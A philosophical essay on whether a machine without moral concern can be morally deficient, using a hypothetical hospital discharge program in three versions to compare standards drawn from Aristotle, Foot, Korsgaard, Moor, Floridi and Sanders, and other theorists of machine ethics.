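# Can a machine that lacks moral concern be morally deficient?

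## What it means to call a machine morally stupid

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) often call a system amoral, indifferent, psychopathic or ethically stupid. To describe a person this way is a criticism, and normally suggests that the person ought to have cared more. The words are harder to interpret when applied to a machine, because most people who use them do not believe that the machine cares about anything. It is unclear whether something that cares about nothing can fall short of a moral standard, or whether moral standards do not apply to it at all, as with a stone or a spreadsheet. The question spans moral philosophy, the philosophy of mind (what does caring consist in?) and machine ethics, which studies how to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways.

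### One patient, three programs

Suppose a hospital uses a computer program to decide who goes home. Each morning the program proposes discharges, which take effect unless a doctor steps in, and on a busy day no doctor does. One patient is an 84-year-old woman, ten days out from a hip operation. Her wound has healed and her blood tests are normal, but she is unsteady on her feet, she lives alone on a second floor, and nobody will look in on her. A sensible nurse would keep her in until someone had arranged help.

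In version 1, the program discharges her because it does not register that she is at risk. Its calculation uses the wound, the temperature chart and the blood results, but does not represent who will be at home.

Version 2 also writes assessments. It correctly writes in her notes that she will probably fall, that nobody would find her for a day or more, and that sending her home is wrong. It then sends her home, because it maximises a score that counts free beds and its assessment of her does not affect that score.

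Version 3 keeps her in because the hospital has added a rule that deducts points for discharging anyone over eighty who lives alone without home help. The deduction is larger than the gain from a free bed. Nothing else in the program relates to her welfare, so without the rule it would discharge her.

None of the three cares about her, or about anything else. That is a stipulation of the example.

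Similar but more modest programs already exist. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review of AI tools for moving patients between care settings, identified fifteen that deal with discharge and follow-up, including one that predicts which patients will be unable to go straight home after elective spine surgery. *Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients* describes a model that suggests where older people should go after an operation. Its suggestions matched experts' 82% of the time, against 73% for standard care. That result comes from internal validation, not from use on a working ward, and the model only gives probabilities to surgeons, who make the decision. The invented program differs mainly by acting on its own score.

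Which versions are morally deficient? That is, which of them fall short of a moral standard that properly applies to them?

If we judge by what happens to the patient, versions 1 and 2 fail and version 3 passes. That outcome is easy to check, but this standard treats versions 1 and 2 as equally bad. Many people will feel that version 2 is worse, because the program has just output a correct statement of what is wrong with its next action. They are judging by something other than the outcome. If the fault lies in acting against a correct moral statement, then only version 2 fails, and version 1 is merely defective, as a broken thermometer is.

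A nurse might keep the patient in only because the ward fines him for early discharges, when he would otherwise have sent her home. He does the right thing, but most people would still think less of him because he does not care what happens to her. By that test, all three programs fail equally, including the one that got the right result. One could reply that the test does not apply to programs. On this view, the machine did what the hospital installed it to do, which was count beds, so any moral failing belongs to the people who installed it and none of the three programs is deficient.

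Sensible people give all four answers, sometimes within one conversation, but the answers cannot all be right. More information about the program would not help, because everyone in the dispute can read the code and know exactly why the patient went home or stayed.

Version 3 divides people most sharply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson's definition of the goal of machine ethics, which is to create a machine that guides its behaviour by an ideal ethical principle or set of principles. The definition does not mention caring. Two critics of the field, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, had argued that its members must want either mere safety or a true moral agent with feelings, and that only a human being can be the latter. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral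 Agents*, answered that ethics is about doing the best action, which is more than preventing harm, and that feelings often lead people to behave unethically. If they are right, version 3's lack of feeling need not make it worse, and the question is whether its rule is good. The rule is not very good, since it sends a frail man of seventy-nine home. A reader who still finds something missing in version 3 can point out that someone can very easily modify a robot that follows ethical rules so that it follows unethical ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* reports. People again disagree about whether that is a moral fault in the machine or only a weakness in its engineering.

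### The basic terms

*Moral concern* means being moved by the interests of others, or by right and wrong, for their own sake. The nurse who protects a patient only to avoid a fine lacks moral concern on this occasion, even though an observer would see nothing wrong with what he does.

Conduct is *immoral* when it goes against moral considerations, as burglary does, and *amoral* when it takes no guidance from them at all, as with a flood that ruins houses. Version 1 of the program is plainly amoral. Version 2 is less obviously so, but it is also amoral by this definition. Although its written notes include the moral consideration, they do not guide the discharge. Version 2 looks immoral because a person who says an act is wrong and then does it is usually acting against their conscience, but it is doubtful whether version 2 has anything like a conscience. Version 2 is also the one that invites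 comparison with psychopaths.

In the newspaper essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) accused the chatbot of amorality and printed a conversation in which Watumull asked it whether its moral indifference was immoral. ChatGPT replied that it had no moral beliefs and so could be neither moral nor immoral, that this did not necessarily make it indifferent, and that the people who design, train and use such systems are responsible for aligning them with moral principles. The first part of the reply is correct by definition, since being amoral does not make something immoral. But the reply is very weak evidence about the system, because a chatbot's descriptions of itself depend heavily on how its makers trained it to describe itself, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 is several generations old.

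A *moral agent* is something whose conduct can be right or wrong and which can answer for it. Something has *moral status* if it matters morally in its own right, so that others can wrong it. Philosophers also call such a thing a moral patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes agents as having responsibilities, and moral patients as having rights because harm to them matters. A simple animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices has moral status without being an agent. The woman with the new hip is both an agent and a moral patient, because she can break a promise and the hospital can wrong her. Her bed is neither, so someone who smashes it wrongs only its owner.

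### Four claims that people run together

These terms distinguish four things a person might mean, or seem to imply, by condemning a machine.

1. **The machine falls short morally.** Version 1 could fall short of a standard that applies to whatever decides on discharges, even if blaming it makes no more sense than blaming a lift that drops.
2. **People can rightly blame the machine.** If a program could ever deserve blame, version 2 might deserve it although its reasoning about the patient is faultless.
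3. **The machine reasons badly about morality.** A chatbot could botch every ethical argument that users bring to it and still be nothing that anyone could wrong.
4. **People can wrong the machine.** If some future program could suffer, its owners could wrong it by tormenting it even though it had never fallen short of any moral standard, as is already true of mice.

In their essay on ChatGPT, Chomsky and colleagues quickly merge claims about concern, reasoning and blame. They find in the chatbot's answers a "moral indifference born of unintelligence", which combines a lack of concern with bad reasoning. They then compare this indifference to "the banality of evil", Hannah Arendt's phrase about the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, and to the excuse of the man who was just following orders. The second comparison implies that the chatbot is open to blame, because otherwise it would need no excuse.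 Their evidence is a run of noncommittal answers, mostly about whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. These answers are at most evidence about the chatbot's reasoning, and perhaps not even that, because they themselves blame the programmers for crudely restricting what the system could contribute on controversial subjects.

Claims that differ in meaning may still be true or false together, and some philosophers think that these are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a usual assumption, Kantian in spirit, that every moral agent also has moral status. Anyone who accepts it and judges version 2 open to blame must also accept that people can wrong version 2, which they may not have expected. Many people hold that only a being with conscious experience can matter morally, but *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems without any could in principle still be persons,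 provided that they had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. If so, a machine's moral capacities would bear directly on how people may treat it. These are substantive theses that don't follow from the meaning of "amoral".

### Poor judgement or missing concern

"Morally stupid" is an everyday insult with no agreed definition in philosophy or psychology. People who use it, or a similar phrase, mean different things by it.

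Calling a machine morally stupid can mean that it lacks judgement. An expert interviewed by Discover magazine described a system that answered ethical questions using rules drawn from the wisdom of the crowd. Users soon found that it would approve of any proposal, even genocide, if the sentence ended by promising the greatest possible happiness for all people. The expert called such systems "ethically stupid", meaning incapable of ethical reasoning. This is close to the everyday sense of stupidity, and to Kant's, for whom stupidity was a lack of judgement. Stupidity in this sense does not depend on a lack of moral concern, because a system that cared deeply about humanity could be fooled by the same trick.

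The other use concerns caring. Its best-known source is the novel *Middlemarch*, where Eliot writes that everyone is "born in moral stupidity" and treats the world as an udder that exists to feed them. The passage is about Dorothea Brooke, who has married an elderly scholar, Mr Casaubon. She finds it easy to imagine devoting herself to him and growing wise through him, but hard to feel, as directly as she feels solid objects, that he has "an equivalent centre of self". Dorothea is clever and well-meaning, and her difficulty doesn't come from a missing fact or a faulty inference. In *The Morality of Middlemarch*, Maitzen takes egotism to be the chief obstacle to the sympathy on which Eliot's ethics rests. Maitzen calls Casaubon himself morally deficient, but adds that nobody can expect people so trapped in their own point of view to see realistically or act sympathetically. So a critic can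 call even a human character morally deficient without expecting him to do better.

Medical and legal terms have been just as inconsistent. In 1835 the physician James Cowles Prichard introduced the diagnosis of "moral insanity" for people with disordered feelings but intact powers of reasoning. The British Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 included a class of "moral imbeciles", who were supposed to have both mental weakness and strong vicious or criminal propensities. Prichard's diagnosis placed the disorder in feeling alone, while the Act also required a weak mind. Neither term is still used in medicine or law.

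In the judgement sense, version 1 of the hospital program is morally stupid and version 2 is not, since everything version 2 writes about the patient is true. In the caring sense, version 2 is as morally stupid as anything could be. But Eliot's phrase only partly fits it. Her egoists care a great deal about themselves, while version 2 has no self-interest and gains nothing from the free beds. It lacks concern for others, as they do, but it also lacks the greed that makes them so easy to condemn.

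The difference between the two senses matters because people respond to them differently. Schopenhauer, in a remark quoted on Econlib, observed that we excuse a stupid person because he cannot help it, but would laugh at anyone who offered the same excuse for a bad person, although both qualities are inborn. He concluded that the will is the real person and the intellect only a tool. The Econlib commentator doubts that either quality is wholly inborn, since education can improve both, but agrees that the difference in how people react needs explaining. The contrast is much harder to draw in the hospital program. Version 1 goes wrong because nobody gave it a field for living arrangements, and version 2 because nobody gave its written assessment any weight in the score. A programmer could fix either with a similar edit. Someone who wants to excuse version 1 and condemn version 2 would have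 to show that a weight in a score can play the role Schopenhauer gave to the will.

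## When a missing capacity counts as a defect

One answer to the hospital case was that none of the three programs is morally deficient, because nothing about a program requires it to care. The best argument for that answer is an analogy between the machine and a stone, which cannot see but is not blind.

1. Lacking a capacity is a defect only in a thing of a kind that ought to have that capacity.
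2. Machines are not of a kind that ought to have moral concern.
3. A thing is morally deficient for lacking concern only if the lack is a defect in it.
4. Therefore a machine without moral concern is no more morally deficient than a stone is blind.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to call such a machine morally deficient has to reject a premise. Most of the dispute is about premise 2, which concerns what machines ought to have. But the idea in premise 1 is old and more complicated than it looks.

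### Blindness and kinds

In *The Categories*, Aristotle calls a creature toothless or blind only if it lacks teeth or sight at a time when by nature it should have them. This kind of lack is a privation. Some creatures never have sight, and he does not call them blind.

Aristotle separates privation from plain denial. Of the two statements "Socrates is ill" and "Socrates is not ill", one is always true. But "Socrates has sight" and "Socrates is blind" are both false if Socrates is still too young to see. In the hospital case, "The program does not care about her" is a denial, and it is true of all three versions. "The program is callous" is more like "Socrates is blind", because it adds that the program should have cared. A critic who moves from the first statement to the second needs to argue for that addition. Aristotle would probably have classed the program with the stone, since he held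 that only a human soul can be just or unjust.

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* complicates premise 1 by listing looser senses of "deprived." A plant can be called deprived of eyes, although no plant naturally has them. A mole is deprived of sight compared with its genus, and a blind man compared with his own normal nature. Every machine is deprived of concern in the plant's sense, but so is every stone, so this sense does not imply a defect. The mole's sense applies to the discharge program if we class it with the nurses and doctors who decide when patients go home, because they generally have concern and it does not. But a sightless mole is not a bad mole, so this comparison shows only that the program differs from others in its group. Aristotle also counts violent removal as privation. A company that built a caring system and then removed its concern would have deprived it in that sense, but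 none of the three programs ever had any concern.

Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) offers a reason why the kind matters so much. It argues that "good" and "bad" are attributive adjectives, like "big" and unlike "red", which means that they need a noun to tell us what they mean. If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, then together we know that it is a red car. We could never discover in this way that it is a good car, because there is no separate fact of its being good for one of us to supply. Someone who does not know that a hygrometer is for measuring humidity does not yet know what a good hygrometer is.

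So "this machine is bad" is short for "this machine is a bad something", and using the machine's name does not supply the missing noun. Geach imagines overhearing a conversation about "Seggie" without knowing whether Seggie is a man, a Highland stream, a village or a dog. The listener cannot tell what the speakers mean when they call Seggie good. Many chatbots have personal names, and someone who hears that one of them is bad may take this to mean "a bad person" without any argument that the chatbot is a person.

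In *Normativity* (2008), Judith Jarvis Thomson notes that a good tennis player who also plays chess need not be a good chess player, so being a good tennis player cannot consist in being good and also being a tennis player. NonZeroSum reproduces part of the book in a discussion forum post, *On Goodness and Normativity (Judith Jarvis Thomson)*. Describing later work by Michael Smith that builds on Thomson's, Davis (2016) uses the term "goodness-fixing" for kinds that carry their own standard. Anyone who grasps the concept of a toaster, a burglar or a tennis player already grasps what makes one better or worse.

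Thomson also observes that "this is a good toaster" is presumably not a moral judgement, while "she is a good person" presumably is. So a machine can fail a standard without failing morally. She adds that something can be good in a respect, such as good with children or good for use in making cheesecake, without that respect belonging to any kind. This weakens premise 1, because the hospital's program might be bad with frail patients even if discharge programs are not a kind of thing that ought to be good with them. A defender of the argument can answer that icy pavements are also bad for frail patients but are not morally deficient.

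Philippa Foot connects kinds to morality. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she claimed that moral judgements have the same form as a special kind of evaluation that we make only of living things. According to *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, the goodness judged this way depends directly on how an individual relates to the "life form" of its species. Levy (2009) gives some of the examples. A slow deer is defective even if, one day, a swift deer runs into a trap and the slow one does not. A honeybee that does not dance and a wolf that free-rides on the pack are also defective, although neither need suffer for it. On Foot's view, a human being who cares nothing for others is defective in the same general way. A program has no species and no way of life, so it cannot be defective in this way, and premise 2 seems to follow directly.

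Scott Woodcock argues that either Foot's natural norms yield morally objectionable results or she must be appealing to some standard that does not come from natural norms. Jordan, who defends Foot, accepts that Foot's view relies on a standard not grounded in what is empirically typical, but argues that this does the view no damage. The concession still weakens the case for placing machines beyond moral standards. If we cannot simply read the human moral standard off the habits of the species, then having no species does not by itself put a thing beyond moral standards, and anyone who restricts them to living things has to defend the restriction separately.

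Premise 2 is also plainly false if it means that no standards apply to machines. A hygrometer that sticks at 40% is a bad hygrometer, and Groff and Symons's *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* describes Aristotle as holding generally that the good of anything, artifacts included, is to exist fully as a thing of its kind. Premise 2 has to make the narrower claim that no moral standard that applies to machines requires them to have concern. Such a standard might come from at least four sources.

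### The designer's specification

A specification applies to a device because somebody made it for a purpose and set down what it must do. If it does something else, it malfunctions. Even the claim that norms apply to devices is controversial. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, holds that there are two kinds of norm in technology, one for what engineers ought to do and one for the artifacts themselves. Vaesen rejects a standard position on which norms apply only to human agents, so that "the pump ought to deliver ten litres a minute" would be a remark about engineers.

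Even if Vaesen is right, the shortfall is still technical. If the hospital specified a program that frees beds, all three versions meet the specification. If it specified that nobody should go home to danger, versions 1 and 2 malfunction, and so does version 3 when it discharges the frail 79-year-old man. A malfunction can do grave harm without being a moral failing, just as a ventilator that stops can kill a patient because of a technical fault.

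A company's specification might require its companion robot to care about its owner. A robot that didn't care would fail that requirement, just as a robot of the wrong color would fail a requirement to be blue. Both requirements depend on what the company wants, and a company could want cruelty. Geach accepts that there are good burglars and good cut-throats, whom a commando leader might pick for a special job. Version 2 is disturbing because it works exactly as its makers intended, so a standard it meets for that reason doesn't capture what disturbs people.

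There may also be no specification to consult for a given case, because developers train many current systems on data and do not write out what each should do in every situation. The nearest comparison is with breeding. A beefsteak tomato plant with small fruit falls short of the breeder's standard, but there may be nothing wrong with it as a plant. Training could set a standard in the same loose way, but that standard would belong to the trainer.

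### The role the machine fills

A stone's inability to see is not a defect, but a stone used as a doorstop can be a bad doorstop. A thing gets its role from how people use it, whatever its maker intended, and some roles include moral demands.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, adopt van Wynsberghe and Robbins's distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog works among sick people, but nobody asks it to decide on their care. Corti, an AI system that links emergency callers' breathing patterns to heart attack risk, gives information to human operators, who make the decision. The hospital program does have a moral role, because the hospital has in practice handed it the decision.

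Different roles make different demands. A discharge planner has to protect patients from foreseeable harm. An adviser has to serve the person who asks for advice, and a carer has to notice how someone is doing and respond. A judge has to be fair to both sides, and affection for one of them would disqualify the judge. These demands are more than technical, because a planner must consider the patient's safety whether or not a customer asked for it.

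Groff and Symons supply a human example of someone who falls short of a role without being bad. They borrow from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse the figure of the nice adolescent, who wants to do the right thing but cannot yet tell what it is in an unusual case. They would hesitate to let a human being with only this much moral capacity make high-risk decisions in medicine or in combat, and they think the same of an AI. The teenager is unfit for the work, and is still nice. (Groff and Symons also argue that machine learning cannot take a system beyond the teenager's level, because no rule captures practical wisdom. The point about roles does not need that claim.)

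So versions 1 and 2 are unfit to plan discharges, and so is version 3, even though it gets this patient right. But their lack of concern may not be what makes them unfit. One can object that a role requires only performance, and that wards want nurses who care because such nurses notice things and act on them. If version 3 had a few thousand good rules instead of its single crude one, and protected every patient as reliably as the best nurse, the ward would have no reason to complain about its discharges, even though version 3 would care no more than it does now.

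I think this objection succeeds for discharge planning, and probably for most work where what matters is the decision.

It is less convincing for a carer or a companion, because part of what a lonely patient wants is for somebody to care how she is. A machine in that role could do everything right and still leave out part of the role.

### Agency as such

Perhaps the standard comes from acting itself. Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, argues that action has a built-in standard, as houses do. A house that doesn't keep out rain is a bad house, because providing shelter is what makes something a house. In her view, an action likewise has to be the work of a unified agent who governs herself by principles that could hold for everyone, and a person who falls short of this acts defectively. Nobody can escape the standard by declining to act, since declining is also an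 action. Geach makes the related point that people cannot help choosing how to act, whereas they may or may not want a knife or a horse.

If a machine met Korsgaard's conditions for agency, its indifference would be a moral defect on her account, because it would fall short of a standard that comes with being an agent. None of the three programs meets those conditions, since an agent in her sense can step back from what moves her and ask whether to act on it, and the programs cannot. Sison and Redín make a similar complaint about artificial moral agents generally, which they say select the means to a goal that an algorithm has already fixed. Korsgaard's theory is a form of constructivism, which Schwartz and Velasco (2019) describe as the view that normative claims are true because of our practical commitments as agents. If the commitments have to belong to the agent being judged, such a theory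 has very little basis for judging a program that has none.

Machines qualify as agents more easily on a different account of agency, but its standard for a good agent isn't a moral one. Davis reports Michael Smith's view that a good agent has and exercises, to a high degree, the capacity to know the world and to realise its final desires in it. Strictly, the programs have no desires, but if we treat a score as one, version 2 is a fairly good agent, because it knows exactly what will happen to the patient and it gets its beds. A competent poisoner would also count as a good agent on this test. Korsgaard would say that Smith has left something out of agency, but she would then have to show that even a wholly indifferent agent has reason to care.

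### A standard for whatever can act

Some moral rules seem to apply regardless of what kind of thing is acting. Suppose an intelligent visitor from another planet found the woman on her floor, understood her situation and walked away. Most people would say the visitor did wrong, without first asking what is normal for its species. If a rule against abandoning helpless people applies to anything that can act, the stone is exempt because it cannot act, but the rule might apply to a machine.

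The shortfall here would certainly be moral, but what the rule binds depends on what "act" means. If it covers anything that produces effects in response to inputs, the rule binds thermostats. If it requires understanding what one is doing and being able to let the rule guide it, the rule binds the visitor but seems not to bind the programs. Some philosophers use a standard between these two, as Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders do when they judge artificial agents by whether their actions stay within a moral threshold.

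Geach thinks it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event. In his view, it was bad for Caesar as a living body, but a fine end for Caesar as someone who hoped to be worshipped as a god. For the murderers it was an act, which we can call good or bad. The woman's discharge is likewise bad for her, whatever one thinks of machines, but it can be a bad act by the program only if the program acts.

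Although version 2 looks like the best candidate because its output contains the right moral statement, its assessments have no influence on the discharge. It is like a hospital where one clerk writes careful assessments and another signs the discharges without reading them. Nobody would conclude that the second clerk had defied his conscience.

Version 3 raises another problem, which Geach describes in discussing W. D. Ross and Aquinas. Ross would allow that an act can be right without being morally good. Aquinas would say that a man who gives to a beggar to win praise has done a bad act, which a better intention would have made good. Ross's distinction suits version 3 well. If keeping the patient in is an act, it is the right one, but it has no moral goodness. Aquinas's judgement is harder to apply, because version 3 has no bad intention either.

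The table gives the results, assuming that the hospital specified a program that frees beds, subject in version 3 to the added rule.

| Standard | Version 1 (no data on her home) | Version 2 (writes that discharge is wrong, then discharges) | Version 3 (keeps her because of a rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Role of discharge planner | Unfit | Unfit | Right in her case, unfit overall |
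| Agency as such | Korsgaard: does not apply. Smith: poor, knows too little | Korsgaard: does not apply. Smith: good, if a score counts as a desire | Korsgaard: does not apply. Smith: fair, if a score counts as a desire |
| Whatever can act | Wrong, if it acts at all | Wrong, if it acts at all | Right, if it acts at all, but not morally good |

### Unfit for the work

Only the role standard both applies to the programs without much argument and has moral content. How much of a condemnation is it?

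A defect of this kind does not make a machine wicked. Sison and Redín reject the claim that a cash machine is implicitly ethical because it dispenses the correct amount, as an honest cashier would. They say the machine is merely reliable, and that calling it honest is a mistake like a child's calling a cuddly toy good. By the same reasoning, a cash machine that pays out too little is unreliable but not a thief, and the program that sends the woman home is not cruel.

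One might even say that only the hospital is at fault. Sison and Redín insist that humans alone should decide what to delegate to a machine, and that the law could require a person to stay in control. A surgeon who develops a tremor can stop operating, and does wrong if he hides it and carries on, but the program cannot refuse the job. In this case, the managers are badly at fault for putting a program that counts beds in charge of frail patients.

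But a program can be unfit even when the hospital's managers are not at fault. Suppose they had tested a better program for years, with expert advice, and it then failed in a combination of circumstances that nobody could have foreseen. Perhaps no one would be to blame, but the program would still be unfit to decide such cases. So the hospital's fault does not show that the machine meets the standard.

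Unfitness is a moral deficiency if that means falling short of a moral standard that properly applies, because the demands on a discharge planner are moral demands and apply to whatever does the planning. But it is a thin sort of deficiency, because it depends on the job. If the hospital moved version 2 to ordering bed linen, the program would no longer be unfit, even with its code unchanged, whereas a callous nurse moved to the laundry would still be callous. Even in discharge planning, the deficiency is not one of concern, since better rules could remove it and leave the program as indifferent as before. Someone who finds this too thin to call "moral" can say instead that the program is bad at a job with moral demands, which gives the hospital the same reason to take it off the ward.

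## How machine ethics grades machines

Researchers in machine ethics have built several schemes for sorting or scoring machines by their moral abilities. Most of these schemes deliberately leave out concern, because their inventors wanted to apply them without first settling what a machine can feel. That makes them useful for judging the hospital's programs, which care about nothing. If a critic could use one of them to show that such a program is morally deficient, and not just faulty or dangerous, the critic would have a stronger objection than that the program is unfit for its job.

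### Four kinds of agent and two scales

The philosopher James Moor set out the best-known scheme in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch counts if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground are an example. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in many situations, work out what should be done, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about things). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

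A machine without concern can do badly on this scheme. Moor describes a program that compares dates but stores only the last two digits of the year. It was an ethical-impact agent until 2000 and an unethical one afterwards. He also says that a computer has a built-in vice if a virus has set it up to send spam. For the date program, "unethical" can only mean that its effects had turned harmful, because its code was the same on 1 January 2000 as it had been the day before.

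Version 1 of the hospital program is an unethical impact agent in this sense. Version 3 is an implicit ethical agent with one crude safeguard. Version 2 is harder to place, because the part that writes the notes looks like an explicit ethical agent, while the part that discharges the woman only has a bad impact. Moor allows a machine to be more than one kind of agent, but that does not determine how we should judge version 2 as a whole.

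Moor adds that explicit agents act *from* ethics and not merely according to it. Kant drew a similar distinction with his shopkeeper, who charges fair prices to keep his customers and so acts in accordance with duty but not from it. Moor's "from" must be weaker than Kant's, since Moor doesn't require an explicit agent to have a will. On a natural reading, he requires the machine's ethical principles to produce its decision. Version 2 fails this weaker test because its notes don't produce its decisions. A better version 3, which worked from general principles about frailty and risk, would pass and still be indifferent to the patient.

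Moor suggests testing whether a machine is ethically competent by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it to justify its decisions. He prefers justification because people often disagree about the right decision. Version 2 would do very well if we asked only for its view of the patient, since it argues as well as any nurse could for keeping her in, but it doesn't keep her in. A test of justifications therefore also needs to check whether they are connected to what the machine does.

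Moor does not think a lack of consciousness rules out ethical competence. A chess computer isn't conscious, but it plays well because it gets the right information and processes it properly. He thinks a database of human needs might likewise make up for a lack of empathy. The chess comparison works if being good at ethics consists in making good choices, as being good at chess consists in making good moves. But someone who faults version 3 for not caring denies that making good choices is enough.

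Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen grade machines on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. A hammer has neither. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but very little sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program that teaches medical ethics, is sensitive but does nothing on its own. They say a machine has *operational morality* when its moral qualities come entirely from its designers and users, as with a child safety lock. To have *functional morality*, a machine must itself be able to assess and respond to moral challenges.

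All three hospital programs have a lot of autonomy, because their discharges take effect unless a doctor steps in. Version 1 resembles the autopilot. Version 2 assesses the moral challenge but does not respond to it, so it lacks functional morality.

A low score on these scales is not in itself a fault, since a tool like a hammer doesn't need moral sensitivity. It becomes a fault if machines ought to be more sensitive the more autonomous they are. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) quotes a passage in which Allen, Wallach and a colleague come close to saying this. They write that as systems work on their own in more settings, it becomes more important for them to have "ethical subroutines". By that standard all three programs fall short, whether or not they feel anything. But the hospital could remove the shortfall by having a doctor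 approve every discharge, which would make the programs less autonomous without making them more sensitive.

### Evil by numbers

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, go further and apply the words "good" and "evil" to machines without minds. Their method starts with a *level of abstraction*, the set of features, or observables, used to describe a system. A ward doctor might describe the discharge program by the charts that go in and the discharges that come out, and a programmer by its variables and lines of code.

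At the chosen level, an agent has to meet three criteria:

- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Seen from the ward, the program is interactive because a new blood result changes its list, and autonomous because it draws up the list every morning without anyone asking. It isn't adaptable, since its scoring never changes. Suppose the hospital lets all three versions revise the value of a free bed each month based on recent admissions. The doctor now sees a program that changes its own rules, so it qualifies as an agent. The programmer sees a fixed routine that updates a number, and could reasonably deny that any rule has changed. Floridi and Sanders accept that agency depends on the level of abstraction, but this has the awkward result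 that a machine could stop being a moral agent because somebody read its code.

The next step is to set a moral threshold on the observables. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and morally evil if some action violates it. The method works best when the observables are numbers, so here is an invented one. For each discharge *d*, let *r*(*d*) be the chance, as independent assessors estimate it, that within a week the patient will lie injured for twelve hours before anyone finds her. Set the threshold at 2%. Then:

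- the program is good if *r*(*d*) ≤ 2% for every discharge *d*;
- the program is evil if *r*(*d*) > 2% for at least one discharge *d*.

The assessors put the risk at 15% for the woman with the new hip and at 9% for the frail 79-year-old man. Versions 1 and 2 send both patients home, and version 3 keeps the woman but sends the man home, so all three are evil. If the hospital raises the threshold to 10%, version 3 becomes good without any change to its code, provided it sends nobody riskier home.

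So a program that cares about nothing can be evil on this account. Floridi and Sanders soften the verdict by separating an agent's morality from its responsibility. A program can be accountable, meaning that it is the source of the evil and someone has to correct it or switch it off, but not responsible, because it does not deserve blame. "Evil" also does not have to imply malice. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, starts from the traditional contrast between moral evil, such as torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes, and argues that autonomous software has produced a hybrid of the two.

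This method is practical because a ward can agree on a threshold, check the program's record against it and withdraw the program without settling any question about minds. The method also applies to animals and organisations, which Floridi and Sanders count as possible moral agents too.

The definition is also very harsh. A nurse who misjudges one patient in thirty years crosses the threshold and counts as evil, while a program that has only ever discharged healthy young men counts as good. A defender could replace "some action" with a rate of violations above a tolerable limit. But then "evil" seems to mean only a high failure rate, which hospitals can already describe in plainer words.

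### Entities without agency

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who works on computer ethics, argues that a computer's behaviour doesn't make it a moral agent. She counts computers as moral entities but not moral agents, because an agent acts on its own intentions and a computer forms none. Unlike a stone, though, a computer isn't morally neutral, because designers build purposes into it and users put those purposes to use. On her view, the programmers and managers discharge the woman by means of the program. The program belongs in any moral account of what happened, but it isn't one of the wrongdoers. Brey (2014) similarly describes technological artefacts as "moral factors" in the networks of people and things to which they belong.

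Johnson's view explains why version 2 reflects so badly on the hospital. It is harder to apply to a machine that has drifted far from what anyone intended. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that changes its own code could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it, a question that Floridi and Sanders had not explored deeply. Johnson could reply that people still decide to release such a program.

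Robert Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, raises a different objection. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will most likely live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily. Sparrow expects most readers to find this shallow. Nobody thinks the same of Brian, who uses an app to work out compound interest on a mortgage. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but Adam's decision is his own, and Adam, not the app, will feel remorse if he comes to think it was wrong.

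Sparrow argues that moral advice gets much of its weight from the life the adviser has led and how seriously they speak. A machine has no life that could show an understanding of what is at stake, and it lacks an expressive face and body. We therefore have no way to tell a wise machine from a foolish one, and he concludes that machines "can neither be wise nor foolish". Anyone who accepts this can't call them morally stupid either. Version 2's notes would only be true sentences of the kind one might find in a book, rather than insight or hypocrisy.

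This argument is more convincing about advice than about conduct. Adam shouldn't hand his decision to an app, but that doesn't show that a machine can't fall short in what it does. On conduct, Sparrow argues that a choice is a machine's own moral decision only if we can make sense of the machine feeling remorse for it, and he doubts that any output could establish that the remorse was real. Even if a thing incapable of remorse is never guilty, one could still say that it falls short, since we think worse of a person who has never felt remorse. Sparrow can answer that we expect remorse of people, which returns us to the question of what kind of thing the machine is.

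### Safe machines or moral ones

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather drop the moral vocabulary. Lift doors can crush people, so engineers fit them with sensors, and lawn mowers have guards over their blades. They argue that machine ethicists who want to prevent harm should build safe machines and call them safe, and that those who want something more than safety should explain what it is. They add that we can make even unpredictable machines safe by restricting where they work. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but its moves don't hurt anyone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe it cares about them, and they call for a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

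On this approach, versions 1 and 2 are unsafe, version 3 is a little safer, and none of them has any further moral fault.

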